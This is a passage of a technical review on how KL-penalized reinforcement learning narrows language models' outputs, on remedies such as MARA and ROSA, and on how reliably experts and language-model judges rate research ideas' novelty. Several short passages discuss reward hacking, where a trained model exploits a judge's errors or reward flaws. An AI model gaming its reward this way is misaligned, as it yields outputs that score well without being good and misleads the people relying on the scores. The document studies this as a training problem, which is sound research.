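*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that the model can't collapse, because the penalized solution gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference model does. This is true but weak, since a nonzero probability can be as small as one in 10^43.

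GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings, the training objective itself leads to a narrow range of outputs, even with perfect training and unlimited computing power. When rewards differ and β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers. When two answers have equal rewards, their original odds persist whatever β is, so an answer that was 1,000 times rarer than the other before training stays 1,000 times rarer.

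They tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the original model already preferred, and the rest settled on 2. The formula alone doesn't explain this result, because it would have kept the two answers at their original odds, with 1 more likely than 2. The penalty was probably too weak to stop the drift that Dang and colleagues describe for unpenalized training.

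Some researchers blame the loss of variety on the type of KL divergence used as the penalty. The usual choice is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's outputs. The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so it becomes very large if the trained model drops something the reference model produces. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes the forward KL as a way to preserve variety, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also traces collapse to the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, showing that either type can have a solution with one peak or several, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. They also show that equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other under both types. The forward KL is a sensible way to avoid losing answers, but it won't make rare answers common.

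Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives rare ideas the extra reward that the formula requires. Among the outputs that score above a threshold, it finds the one that was most common under the reference model and gives the others that output's reward plus β × log(p_common / p_rare). The ideal solution then makes every output above the threshold equally likely. On the task with 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both answers about equally often.

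They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real users' requests and scored its answers to creative questions with a second reward model that was not used in training. GRPO and RLOO are standard training algorithms.

| Training | Proxy reward | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
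| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with the forward KL had a slightly lower proxy reward than RLOO, but it scored higher on the second reward model and gave more kinds of answer. Each of those two gains is only about twice its standard error. All four trained models scored below the untrained one on diversity of meaning, so whether MARA preserved variety depends on the measure. The choice of measure also mattered when the team used MARA to design drug molecules. In one setting, it found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but they fell into fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67).

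MARA could reduce reward hacking or make it worse. It gives no extra weight to outputs that score far above the threshold, so a greatly overrated output can't crowd out everything else. But it also raises the probability of any rare trick that scores above the threshold, and if the trick has thousands of variants, together they could take up most of the probability.

Other proposals change a different part of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty can only counteract. It divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model's output probabilities become proportional to reward. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference model to encourage less common lines of reasoning. According to a summary of *SAGE* for general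 readers, it keeps the penalty because models can exploit flaws in the reward without it.

### Which assumptions make the results differ

The theorems are consistent with one another because they rest on the same formula, but they use different baselines. Dang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues reward every correct answer equally and show that penalized training preserves more variety than unpenalized training. GX-Chen and colleagues compare the penalized solution with an even spread over all good answers, and show that it falls short unless the reference model was already close to even.

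The range of outputs also depends on whether the judge gives binary or graded scores. The judge in *Debate as Reward* gave only 0 or 1, so all the ideas it accepted received the same reward, and the formula would keep them in their original proportions. With graded scores, such as those from the tournament Tong and colleagues used, a small β can turn a slight preference into near certainty. Most judges of research ideas give graded scores, so the theorems about equal rewards are probably too optimistic for them.

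Variety can also fall because training removes unsound ideas. Suppose a model produces 10 sound ideas with a probability of 2 percent each and 80 unsound ones with a probability of 1 percent each. Training that removes only the unsound ideas cuts the effective number of ideas from 87 to 10, even though it keeps every sound one. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this point about entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a model's outputs are. It proposes a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution of correct answers, so training can still move probability from wrong answers to right ones. The diversity of research proposals, like their novelty, is therefore best measured only among proposals that pass a soundness check.

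In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) seek the model with the most spread-out outputs, provided that its average reward is at least that of ordinary penalized training and its KL divergence is no greater. The solution resembles the formula above but raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1, which narrows the gap between common and rare outputs. At their settings for training on preference pairs, the power works out to about 0.71, so original odds of 1,000 to 1 between equally rewarded outputs would become about 140 to 1. In tests on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the standard method reduced diversity in most cases, and the new method produced more diverse outputs than the standard one in every case. Ordinary penalized training may therefore reduce variety more than its level of quality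 requires.

### What happened when experimenters varied the penalty

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) provided the best-known early evidence that reinforcement learning reduces variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, using a KL weight of 0.05. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much each post's summaries differed in wording, meaning and logical content.

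The model's summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than those of the supervised model it started from, but variety in logical content did not differ meaningfully. In a parallel experiment with an older family of models, the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06 at the largest size. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Choosing the best of 16 summaries with the reward model did not reduce variety in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the loss.

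This comparison can't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because every reinforcement learning run used one. The paper's appendix tests the penalty more directly by varying its weight across 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher weights led to less diversity and generally worse performance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weight did not offer a way to trade between diversity and performance.

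That result is odd because a strong penalty should have restored variety. As β grows, the ideal solution approaches the reference model, here the more varied supervised model. Something about the training process probably prevented this, but the paper doesn't identify what. The error bars measure differences in diversity between posts, not between repeated training runs, so chance could also have played a part.

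Later experiments that varied the penalty and measured variety got different results.

| Experiment | Task | Variety under a stronger penalty | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Summarizing posts | Fell | Generally fell |
| Wang and colleagues | Finding paths in a network | Rose | Training accuracy fell |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Writing 1 or 2 | One answer left in all but one run | Nearly full reward in most runs |

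Only the path-finding experiment shows the expected trade of accuracy for variety, and it used a one-layer model on an artificial task. In the coding experiment described earlier, a small KL penalty also helped by preventing a collapse into maximum-length output. But none of these experiments involved research ideas or measured how far outputs were from existing work. Experimenters can't reliably predict a KL penalty's effect on an idea generator from the formula or the earlier sweeps, so they will have to vary the penalty's weight and measure the result.

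### When judges disagree about an unusual idea

The earlier example with five proxies showed that a cautious ensemble can reject an unusual idea that the plain mean would choose. For a smaller example, suppose three judges score a conventional idea 6, 6 and 6, and an unusual idea 9, 8 and 4. Ranking by the mean selects the unusual idea, 7 to 6, while ranking by the lowest score selects the conventional one, 6 to 4.

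With uncertainty weighting, the result depends on the variance weight λ. The unusual idea's scores have a variance of about 4.67, so the two ideas tie when 7 − 4.67λ = 6, which gives a λ of about 0.21. Any larger weight favors the conventional idea.

Two mild defenses can together rule out an idea that would survive either one alone, so testing them separately can miss the loss. Suppose an unusual idea was originally 1,000 times rarer than a conventional one, and training uses a KL penalty with β = 0.05. The unusual idea then needs 0.35 more reward than the conventional one to become equally likely. If the KL penalty is the only defense and reward is the plain mean, the unusual idea's advantage is 1.0, so it wins easily. With a variance weight of 0.2 and no KL penalty, its advantage shrinks to 0.07, but it still wins. With both defenses, that 0.07 is less than the 0.35 it needs, and the conventional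 idea ends up about 260 times as likely. Adding the KL penalty lowers the variance weight at which the conventional idea becomes the preferred one from 0.21 to 0.14.

### Using disagreement to increase variety

The cautious rules treat disagreement between judges as a warning, whereas *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a reason to produce several kinds of output. If nobody knows which judge is right, a set of ideas that includes something good by each judge's standard is safer than many copies of one idea.

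The method Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA) samples several outputs at a time. Its main version takes each judge's highest score in the set and averages those scores. An output raises this average only if at least one judge scores it above every other output in the set, so a second copy of an idea adds nothing.

With the scores from the example above, a pair of conventional ideas earns 6 and a pair of unusual ones earns 7. A mixed pair earns the average of 9, 8 and 6, which is 7.67. If the model draws two ideas independently, it maximizes its expected score by producing the unusual idea 71 percent of the time and the conventional one 29 percent. Training on the mean alone would favor only the unusual idea, and training on the minimum would favor only the conventional one.

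The paper proves that if each judge rewards exactly one answer, no two judges reward the same answer, and the judges have equal weight, then the best solution produces all the rewarded answers equally often. Giving some judges more weight shifts the solution toward the answers they reward. In one experiment, four judges each rewarded correct math answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy.

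Another experiment compares ROSA with cautious ensembles. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on math problems, using eight judges that each rewarded answers matching a target. Depending on the run, six, three or one of the eight had the right target. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training, the minimum rule or a rule that subtracted the standard deviation from the mean. It also did better on problems from a different competition when the model had many tries at each.

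The cautious rules were unlikely to work in this setup. When some of the eight judges have wrong targets, no answer can satisfy them all, so the lowest score is always 0 and the minimum rule gives the model nothing to learn from. The other cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation of the judges' scores from their mean. A correct answer that three of the eight judges reward has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores about −0.11, while an answer that no judge rewards scores 0. The rule therefore ranks an answer that every judge rejects above a correct one that a minority accepts, and a good but unfamiliar research idea could easily be one that only a minority accepts.

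ROSA has the opposite weakness. It gives a share of the output to whatever each judge scores highest, including a trick that exploits only one judge's errors. This does little harm in mathematics, where someone can check the answers afterward and keep the right one. With research ideas, whoever chooses which ones to pursue would have to do more of the filtering.

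## How reliably can people and language models rate an idea's novelty?

When two experts rate the same research idea for novelty on a ten-point scale, their scores differ by two points or more about half the time. Averages over many ideas are more stable, and some language-model judges now track average expert opinion about as well as a single expert does. But a small change in a judge's instructions can reverse many of its verdicts. A real loss of novelty could easily be smaller than the error from either expert disagreement or the wording of a judge's instructions.

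### Expert ratings of 98 ideas

Much of the evidence on expert ratings comes from one set of ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. A language model then put every proposal into the same style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 on novelty and several other qualities without knowing which came from people. Each idea received two to four reviews, which took about half an hour each.

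The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference persisted when the team averaged by idea or by reviewer instead of by review. The comparison may favor the AI system, because the human writers on average placed their submissions only at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas.

The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two random halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. Agreement was 56.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the same measure, agreement among reviewers of finished papers was 66.0 percent at the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9 percent at ICLR 2024.

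The novelty scores also correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.72) and almost not at all with feasibility scores. A defense that made proposals less exciting to read could therefore lower their novelty ratings without making them less original.

### How rater disagreement limits automatic scores

*Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the novelty ratings for 98 of these ideas, half human and half AI-generated. Two reviewers of the same idea differed by 1.80 points on average. They gave the same score 19.6 percent of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.258.

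Disagreement between raters limits how well any automatic score can match them. An alpha of 0.258 means, roughly, that about a quarter of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between ideas, and the rest comes from differences between reviewers. Averaging k reviewers raises that share to

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

and the square root of the result is the highest correlation that a perfect automatic judge could expect to have with the average. "Perfect" here means that the judge always gives the score a very large panel would settle on.

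| Reviewers per idea | Share of variation due to the ideas | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 2.3 (the actual average) | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Liu and colleagues infer a lower maximum from the same ratings. They argue that no method can agree with an expert more closely than experts agree with one another, so their own automatic score, which had a correlation of 0.37 with the average expert rating, is close to the practical maximum. That seems too generous. A second expert's ratings contain noise that a perfect judge's would not, so a perfect judge could agree with an expert more closely than the second expert does. A correlation of 0.37 is a little over half of a maximum of 0.67. The best language model in their test, GPT-5.2, reached 0.43, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.05.

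As with ensembles of reward models, adding reviewers doesn't remove mistakes they all make, such as overrating an idea because none of them knows the older paper that contains it.

### Rating the same ideas after the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, tested the ratings by randomly assigning 43 of the ideas, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people, to researchers who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the resulting short papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

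The average novelty score fell by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and by 0.01 for the human ideas. The AI ideas ended at 4.73 and the human ideas at 4.90, a difference that was not statistically significant. For most qualities, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterward.

The drop in novelty scores is odd because the methods had not changed. The proposals may have made the AI ideas sound more original than they were, or reviewers may have marked novelty down because the results disappointed them. Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points and excitement scores by 1.76. Novelty and excitement scores were closely correlated in the first study, so disappointment probably explains part of the drop in novelty. In either case, novelty ratings depend on more than an idea's relation to earlier work.

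An idea generator that has learned to get high scores from a judge may write more inflated proposals than one trained with a defense. If inflated writing raises novelty ratings, the defense will appear to have reduced originality when it has only removed exaggeration. Si and colleagues found a large drop for one source of ideas and none for the other, so an experimenter can't assume that two generators' proposals are equally inflated.

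### Language-model judges and the middle of the scale

Carrying out every idea is expensive, so developers usually ask a language model to rate novelty. Early results were poor. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues tested how well five language-model evaluators could separate the highest-scoring quarter of ideas from the lowest. Their accuracy ranged from 43.3 to 53.3 percent, below the human reviewers' 56.1 percent.

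In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a larger test, RINoBench, from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored novelty explicitly. They kept papers whose reviewers differed by no more than one point, and converted the scores to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). A language model summarized each paper as a research idea. RINoBench has 1,381 ideas, each with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

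Seven language models, including GPT-5, rated the 277 ideas set aside for testing. None correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4, apparently treating every idea as at least somewhat new. Fifteen ideas is a small sample, but the models also did badly on the other categories. GPT-5 had the highest average F1 across the five categories, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. It scored 17.2, compared with about 18.5 expected from picking categories at random.

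The models' average error was about one point, and none had an average error below 0.93. Schopf and Färber consider this relatively low, but giving every idea a 3 would have produced an average error of 0.86. The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. They covered most of the arguments that human reviewers had made and rarely invented any, so the models seem to have trouble turning a list of old and new elements into a number.

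A judge that avoids the lowest scores can miss a loss of novelty. Suppose a defense turns a fifth of a generator's ideas from "somewhat novel" (3) into copies of existing work (1). The true average falls by 0.4, but if the judge also gives the copies a 3, the measured average stays the same.

### One sentence in the instructions

Experimenters can avoid numerical scales by asking a judge which of two ideas is more novel. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer depends on how the question is asked.

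To find ideas whose novelty was fairly clear, they used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to search reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for passages that praised or disputed a paper's originality. A human annotator agreed with the model's reading of 47 of 50 passages. An idea counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its area. Ideas in the low-novelty group met the opposite conditions. This produced 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones.

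Because judges of idea generators have to rate AI-written ideas, the team also paired each novel idea with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, given only the research area. They assumed the generated idea was always less novel. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had gotten wrong, without knowing the ideas' sources. The professor picked the human idea as more novel every time.

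Six language models then each judged every pair six times, three times in each order. The team changed one feature of the setup at a time. In one version of the instructions, they told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they left out that sentence and asked only which idea was novel. These are the results for pairs with a generated idea, counting a tie as half correct.

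| Judge | Accuracy with the sentence | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 45.8% |

For GPT-5.4, removing the sentence changed the verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs and lowered accuracy by 52.6 points, with ties counted as wrong. These changes show that its verdicts are unstable whether or not the team's assumption about generated ideas is true, since two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. Differences in writing style don't explain the instability, because the effects went in the same direction when the team rewrote all the ideas in one format. In that test, some changes altered more than two thirds of the verdicts.

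The version with the sentence scored best but may not be the best test of novelty. A judge that knows reviewers approved of one idea can look for the one that reads more like a successful conference paper. That strategy would work well on these pairs but badly on pairs where both ideas are AI-written.

Some judges were more fragile than others. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 83 and 100 percent across all ten versions of this test, again counting ties as half correct. But Sternlicht and colleagues found that a judge's performance on human ideas did not predict its performance on generated ones. With ties counted as wrong, removing the sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on human pairs by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to the removal than Claude Opus 4.6.

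In another of their tests, judges compared the ideas of a stronger and a weaker model from the same family. Changing only the instructions reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points. This result matters most for comparing defenses, because a researcher would use a judge in the same way to compare generators trained with and without a defense.

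### Judges that look up the literature

In the same study, Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five abstracts of related papers with each idea. Some judges got better at rating novelty, by 16 points at most, and others did not.

They read ten cases in which a judge's verdict went from correct to wrong after it was given the abstracts. In one, the judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it rated the idea as a mere combination of existing ingredients. In another, the judge had correctly classified a generated idea as a mix of known parts, but reversed its verdict when none of the five abstracts contained the same mix. Retrieved papers can therefore make a judge too strict about new combinations, or too lenient when the search misses the relevant work.

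Earlier work is easy to miss because the same idea can go by different names. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that similar text and similar ideas are different things, so retrieving papers and cross-checking them won't always work. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, an automatic scorer evaluated a proposal to use "probabilistic opinion pooling" to answer questions from conflicting sources. Its search did not find the classical work on "linear opinion pooling", and it rated the proposal 9.79 for novelty. The experts recognized an old technique in a new setting and gave the proposal 5.67.

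Even with unlimited web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two purpose-built systems: the Idea Novelty Checker, which filters and ranks papers before judging, and the novelty-checking agent from the AI Scientist project. Their cheapest ordinary judge beat both by 8 to 29 points and cost as little as 1/32 as much.

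### Do judges prefer ideas that lead nowhere?

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) compared judgments of ideas' novelty with what researchers later published. The language model Llama 3.3 70B generated 200 ideas, half of them with the help of papers published before June 2023. Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months and counted a paper as a match if its text was similar enough to the idea's. An idea's score depended on the citations and publication venue of its most successful match, and an idea with no match scored zero.

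Among the 100 ideas generated with the help of papers, this score had a correlation of −0.29 with the novelty rating from another language model, Qwen3-32B. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some examples support this, such as a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that the judge gave 8 out of 10 overall but Jiang considered too broad to publish.

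But the same correlation could appear if the judge were right. An idea far from existing work is less likely to have close followers within 30 months, so this measure would count a correct high rating as an error. An original idea that nobody has pursued gets the same score of zero as an empty one. Jiang acknowledges this bias toward conformity. It also affected the reward in *Debate as Reward*, which required ideas to match an existing paper.

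Another possible explanation is the judge's training data. Qwen3-32B came out in 2025, so that data probably included many of the later papers. If an idea written from the perspective of June 2023 anticipated one of those papers, the judge may have rated it as less novel.

The evidence is also limited. Among the 100 ideas generated without papers, the correlation was −0.14 and not statistically significant, and even −0.29 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in ranks. Expert ratings of the ideas that matched nothing would help show whether they were empty or ahead of their time. Without such ratings, the result shows that judged novelty poorly predicts which ideas researchers will soon publish, but not whether those judgments measure novelty.

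### A judge comparable to the experts

The best evidence for language-model judges comes from *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, May 2026), which tested a judge built from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 98 ideas that Liu and colleagues had reanalyzed. The judge reads the ten most relevant papers from a literature search, then scores the idea from 1 to 10. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the average expert score. On ideas with at least two reviews, it differed from individual experts by 1.70 points on average, while experts differed from one another by 1.73.

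The second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a score that never varies can avoid large errors without containing any information about which ideas are novel. If expert scores roughly follow a bell curve, giving every idea the overall average of 5.2 would produce an average difference of about 1.5 points, which is smaller than the judge's.

The correlation is better evidence. Since the limit on correlation with the available ratings is about 0.67, the judge's 0.41 suggests a correlation of about 0.6 with the opinion of a very large panel. By the earlier calculation, the figure for a single expert would be about 0.51, so the judge seems to have been at least as informative as one expert reviewer on this set of ideas.

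This can be true even though other researchers found judges unreliable. A judge that puts ideas in the right order can achieve a high correlation even if it never uses the bottom of the scale, whereas RINoBench requires the right category. Shen and colleagues also tested fixed instructions, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that a judge can do well with one set of instructions and badly with another. The age of the models also matters, since the evaluators that did no better than chance in 2024 were much older.

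The 98 ideas may also be an unusually easy test for the judge. They all concern prompting, and half come from one system. Si and colleagues published the review scores in 2024, so a model released later could have seen them in training. Shen and colleagues later used their judge on biomedical problems, where these expert scores are weaker evidence of its accuracy.

They did run a smaller human study in that field. Their method finds an analogy in another discipline and borrows a solution from it, such as using a technique for locating earthquakes to find the sources of electrical signals in the brain. Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 of these solutions with ones from a simpler method that also drew on other fields. They chose the analogy-based solution as more novel 78 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, was 0.445. People may agree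 better when they compare two clearly different ideas than when they score each one.

The same researchers agreed much less about whether the analogy-based solutions were reasonable (kappa of 0.155) than about whether the simpler method's solutions were (0.416). This makes valid novelty harder to measure, because the raters agreed less about the soundness of the more unusual ideas, which a cautious defense is most likely to remove.

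### How small a loss could ratings detect?

Suppose an experimenter trains one idea generator with a defense and another without it, and has experts rate n ideas from each. If s is the standard deviation of the ideas' average scores, the smallest difference that the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, is about

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

In the 2024 study, the AI ideas had an s of 1.39 and about 2.2 reviews each. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

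| Ideas per generator | Total reviews | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | about 220 | 0.79 points |
| 100 | about 440 | 0.55 points |
| 200 | about 890 | 0.39 points |
| 750 | about 3,300 | 0.20 points |

An experiment the size of the 2024 study could therefore detect a loss about as large as the gap that study found between human and AI ideas, but probably not a loss half that large. Detecting a loss of 0.2 points would take more than 1,700 hours of reviewing and cost more than $80,000 at the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid. Goel and colleagues used 225 hours of expert evaluation for research plans, which is enough time for about 430 such reviews. That many reviews would be enough to detect a difference of a little over half a point.

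Spreading the same number of reviews over more ideas makes smaller differences detectable, and additional AI-generated ideas are easy to generate. With 220 reviews and one reviewer per idea, the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.79 to about 0.67 points. Single ratings would be too noisy for picking out the best ideas, but they are adequate for comparing averages.

Counting ideas that are both valid and novel takes even larger samples. The first section's hypothetical rates were 20 per hundred for the untrained model, 8 after undefended training and 15 with a defense. Even if raters never made a mistake, it would take about 320 ideas from each model to show that the defense beat undefended training, and about 900 from each to show that it still fell short of the untrained model.

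These figures cover only random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Inflated proposals would also bias the ratings, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce that bias. It could account for some of the one-point drop in the follow-up study.

Language-model judges make large samples practical, but the judges are still biased. With 1,000 pairs of ideas, an experimenter could expect to detect a rise in a generator's share of wins from 50 to about 54.4 percent. Kargupta and colleagues used a language model to compare novelty and reported a gain of 5.3 points from their extra reward. Sternlicht and colleagues moved the share of wins by up to 29 points without changing either generator, so a difference of a few points is convincing only if it holds under several reasonable wordings of the question.

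## What do embedding distances and diversity scores capture?

Experimenters can also score originality without a judge, by measuring how far an idea's text is from existing papers or from a model's other ideas. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they depend on topic and style as well as on the ideas. Researchers who have compared them with expert opinion have found only a weak match.

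### Turning text into distances

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that represents a text. A trained model called an encoder produces the list, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual distance between two texts with embeddings a and b is the cosine distance:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length |a| is the square root of a · a. The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

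Suppose an encoder gave each text only two numbers, and encoded three ideas as A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (4, −3). Each vector has a length of 5. The dot product of A and B is 24, so their cosine distance is 1 − 24/(5 × 5), or 0.04. The distance from B to C is 0.72, and from A to C it is 1.

### Distance from existing papers

To score novelty, an experimenter embeds the idea and a collection of papers, then averages the distances to the closest papers:

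novelty(x) = average of d(x, p) over the k papers p nearest to x

In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu and colleagues tested a simple version with k = 1, which measures the distance to the most similar paper. In *MindFlow*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the distance to every paper in the reference set. Averaging can score a copied idea above a new one. If an idea duplicates one of ten papers and is 0.6 away from each of the other nine, its average distance is 0.54, although its distance to the nearest paper is 0. A new idea that is 0.5 away from all ten scores 0.50.

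The *MindFlow* experiment also allows a rough comparison with human opinion, because six experts ranked proposals from four idea generators on 50 queries. The AI Scientist system came last for novelty on both the embedding score and the experts' rankings. The system from Si and colleagues' study had a slightly higher embedding score than VIRSCI, a team of language-model agents (0.474 against 0.457), but the experts preferred VIRSCI, whose win rate for the novelty of the proposed method was 61.3 percent, against 32.5 percent for the other system.

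### Distance among a model's own ideas

The most common diversity score is the average pairwise distance:

D(S) = average of d(x, y) over all pairs of ideas x and y in the set S

The average pairwise distance for A, B and C is 0.59. This average can hide repetition. Suppose a model writes 100 proposals, 50 of them copies of one idea and 50 copies of another, and the two ideas are 1 apart. The average pairwise distance is 0.51. If a second model writes 100 different proposals, each 0.5 from all the others, its average is 0.50, so the model with two ideas appears slightly more diverse than the model with 100. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) also reports the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbor, which would be 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

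Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, and how different the categories were. Several measures did better than average pairwise distance on all three. Graph entropy, which treats the embeddings as a network, did best overall. Experiments on idea generators usually have far fewer outputs per prompt, so this ranking may not carry over.

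### One prompt or many

Kirk and colleagues separated two kinds of diversity in their study of summaries:

- Per-prompt diversity: compute D for all the outputs to one prompt, then average over prompts.
- Across-prompt diversity: take one output from each prompt, then compute D for that set.

A model can vary its wording on every prompt and still propose the same idea everywhere. Suppose a change of wording adds 0.1 to the distance between two proposals, a change of topic adds 0.4 and a change of method adds 0.2. One model answers every prompt, whether about protein folding or traffic, by proposing that two language models debate the problem, and it words each proposal differently. Its per-prompt diversity is 0.1, from wording alone, and its across-prompt diversity is 0.5, from wording and topic. A second model also varies its wording and uses one method per prompt, but its method changes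 from prompt to prompt. Its per-prompt diversity is also 0.1, but its across-prompt diversity is 0.7 because the change of method adds 0.2.

The across-prompt score, unlike the per-prompt score, distinguishes these two models, but only when their values are compared. The first model's 0.5 would look respectable on its own, even though most of it comes from the topics the experimenter chose.

Researchers have tried two ways to remove the effect of topic. *The Value of Not Knowing* (D'Ambrosio, Albalak et al., 2026) subtracts the direction that represents the topic from each embedding before comparing ideas. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2026) scores the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan separately. In the example, scoring the approach alone would show that the first model had only one approach.

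Whether a method appears to raise or lower diversity can depend on which ideas are pooled. Wang and colleagues generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics, either from the topic alone or with eight papers as context, and compared five ways of choosing the papers. When they measured diversity among ideas written from the same eight papers, all five ways reduced it, by 5.6 to 17.9 percent. When they pooled ideas on a topic from different sets of papers, four of the five increased diversity by 10.2 to 18.1 percent, and the fifth left it almost unchanged. Experiments that compare defenses should therefore give every generator the same papers and report diversity both within each set of papers and across sets.

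### Words, contradictions and categories

Other diversity measures don't need embeddings. The simplest is the share of distinct word sequences in a set of outputs, which falls when phrases recur. Longer texts repeat more phrases by chance, so Kirk and colleagues used a version that corrects for length. They warn that most diversity measures still depend on length, and they found no meaningful differences with their measures on longer answers to general instructions. Research proposals are even longer. *Structure Liberates* (2026), which compares repeated research plans, splits any plan that is too long for its encoder into chunks and averages their embeddings, which could dilute the effect of one original paragraph in an otherwise standard plan.

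Token overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Jaccard distance is 1 minus this similarity, and it can be smaller for two opposite claims than for two versions of the same proposal. "Use debate to train a judge" and "Train a reward model through debate" share three of nine words, so their distance is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. "Debate improves the judge" and "Debate harms the judge" share three of five, so their distance is 0.40.

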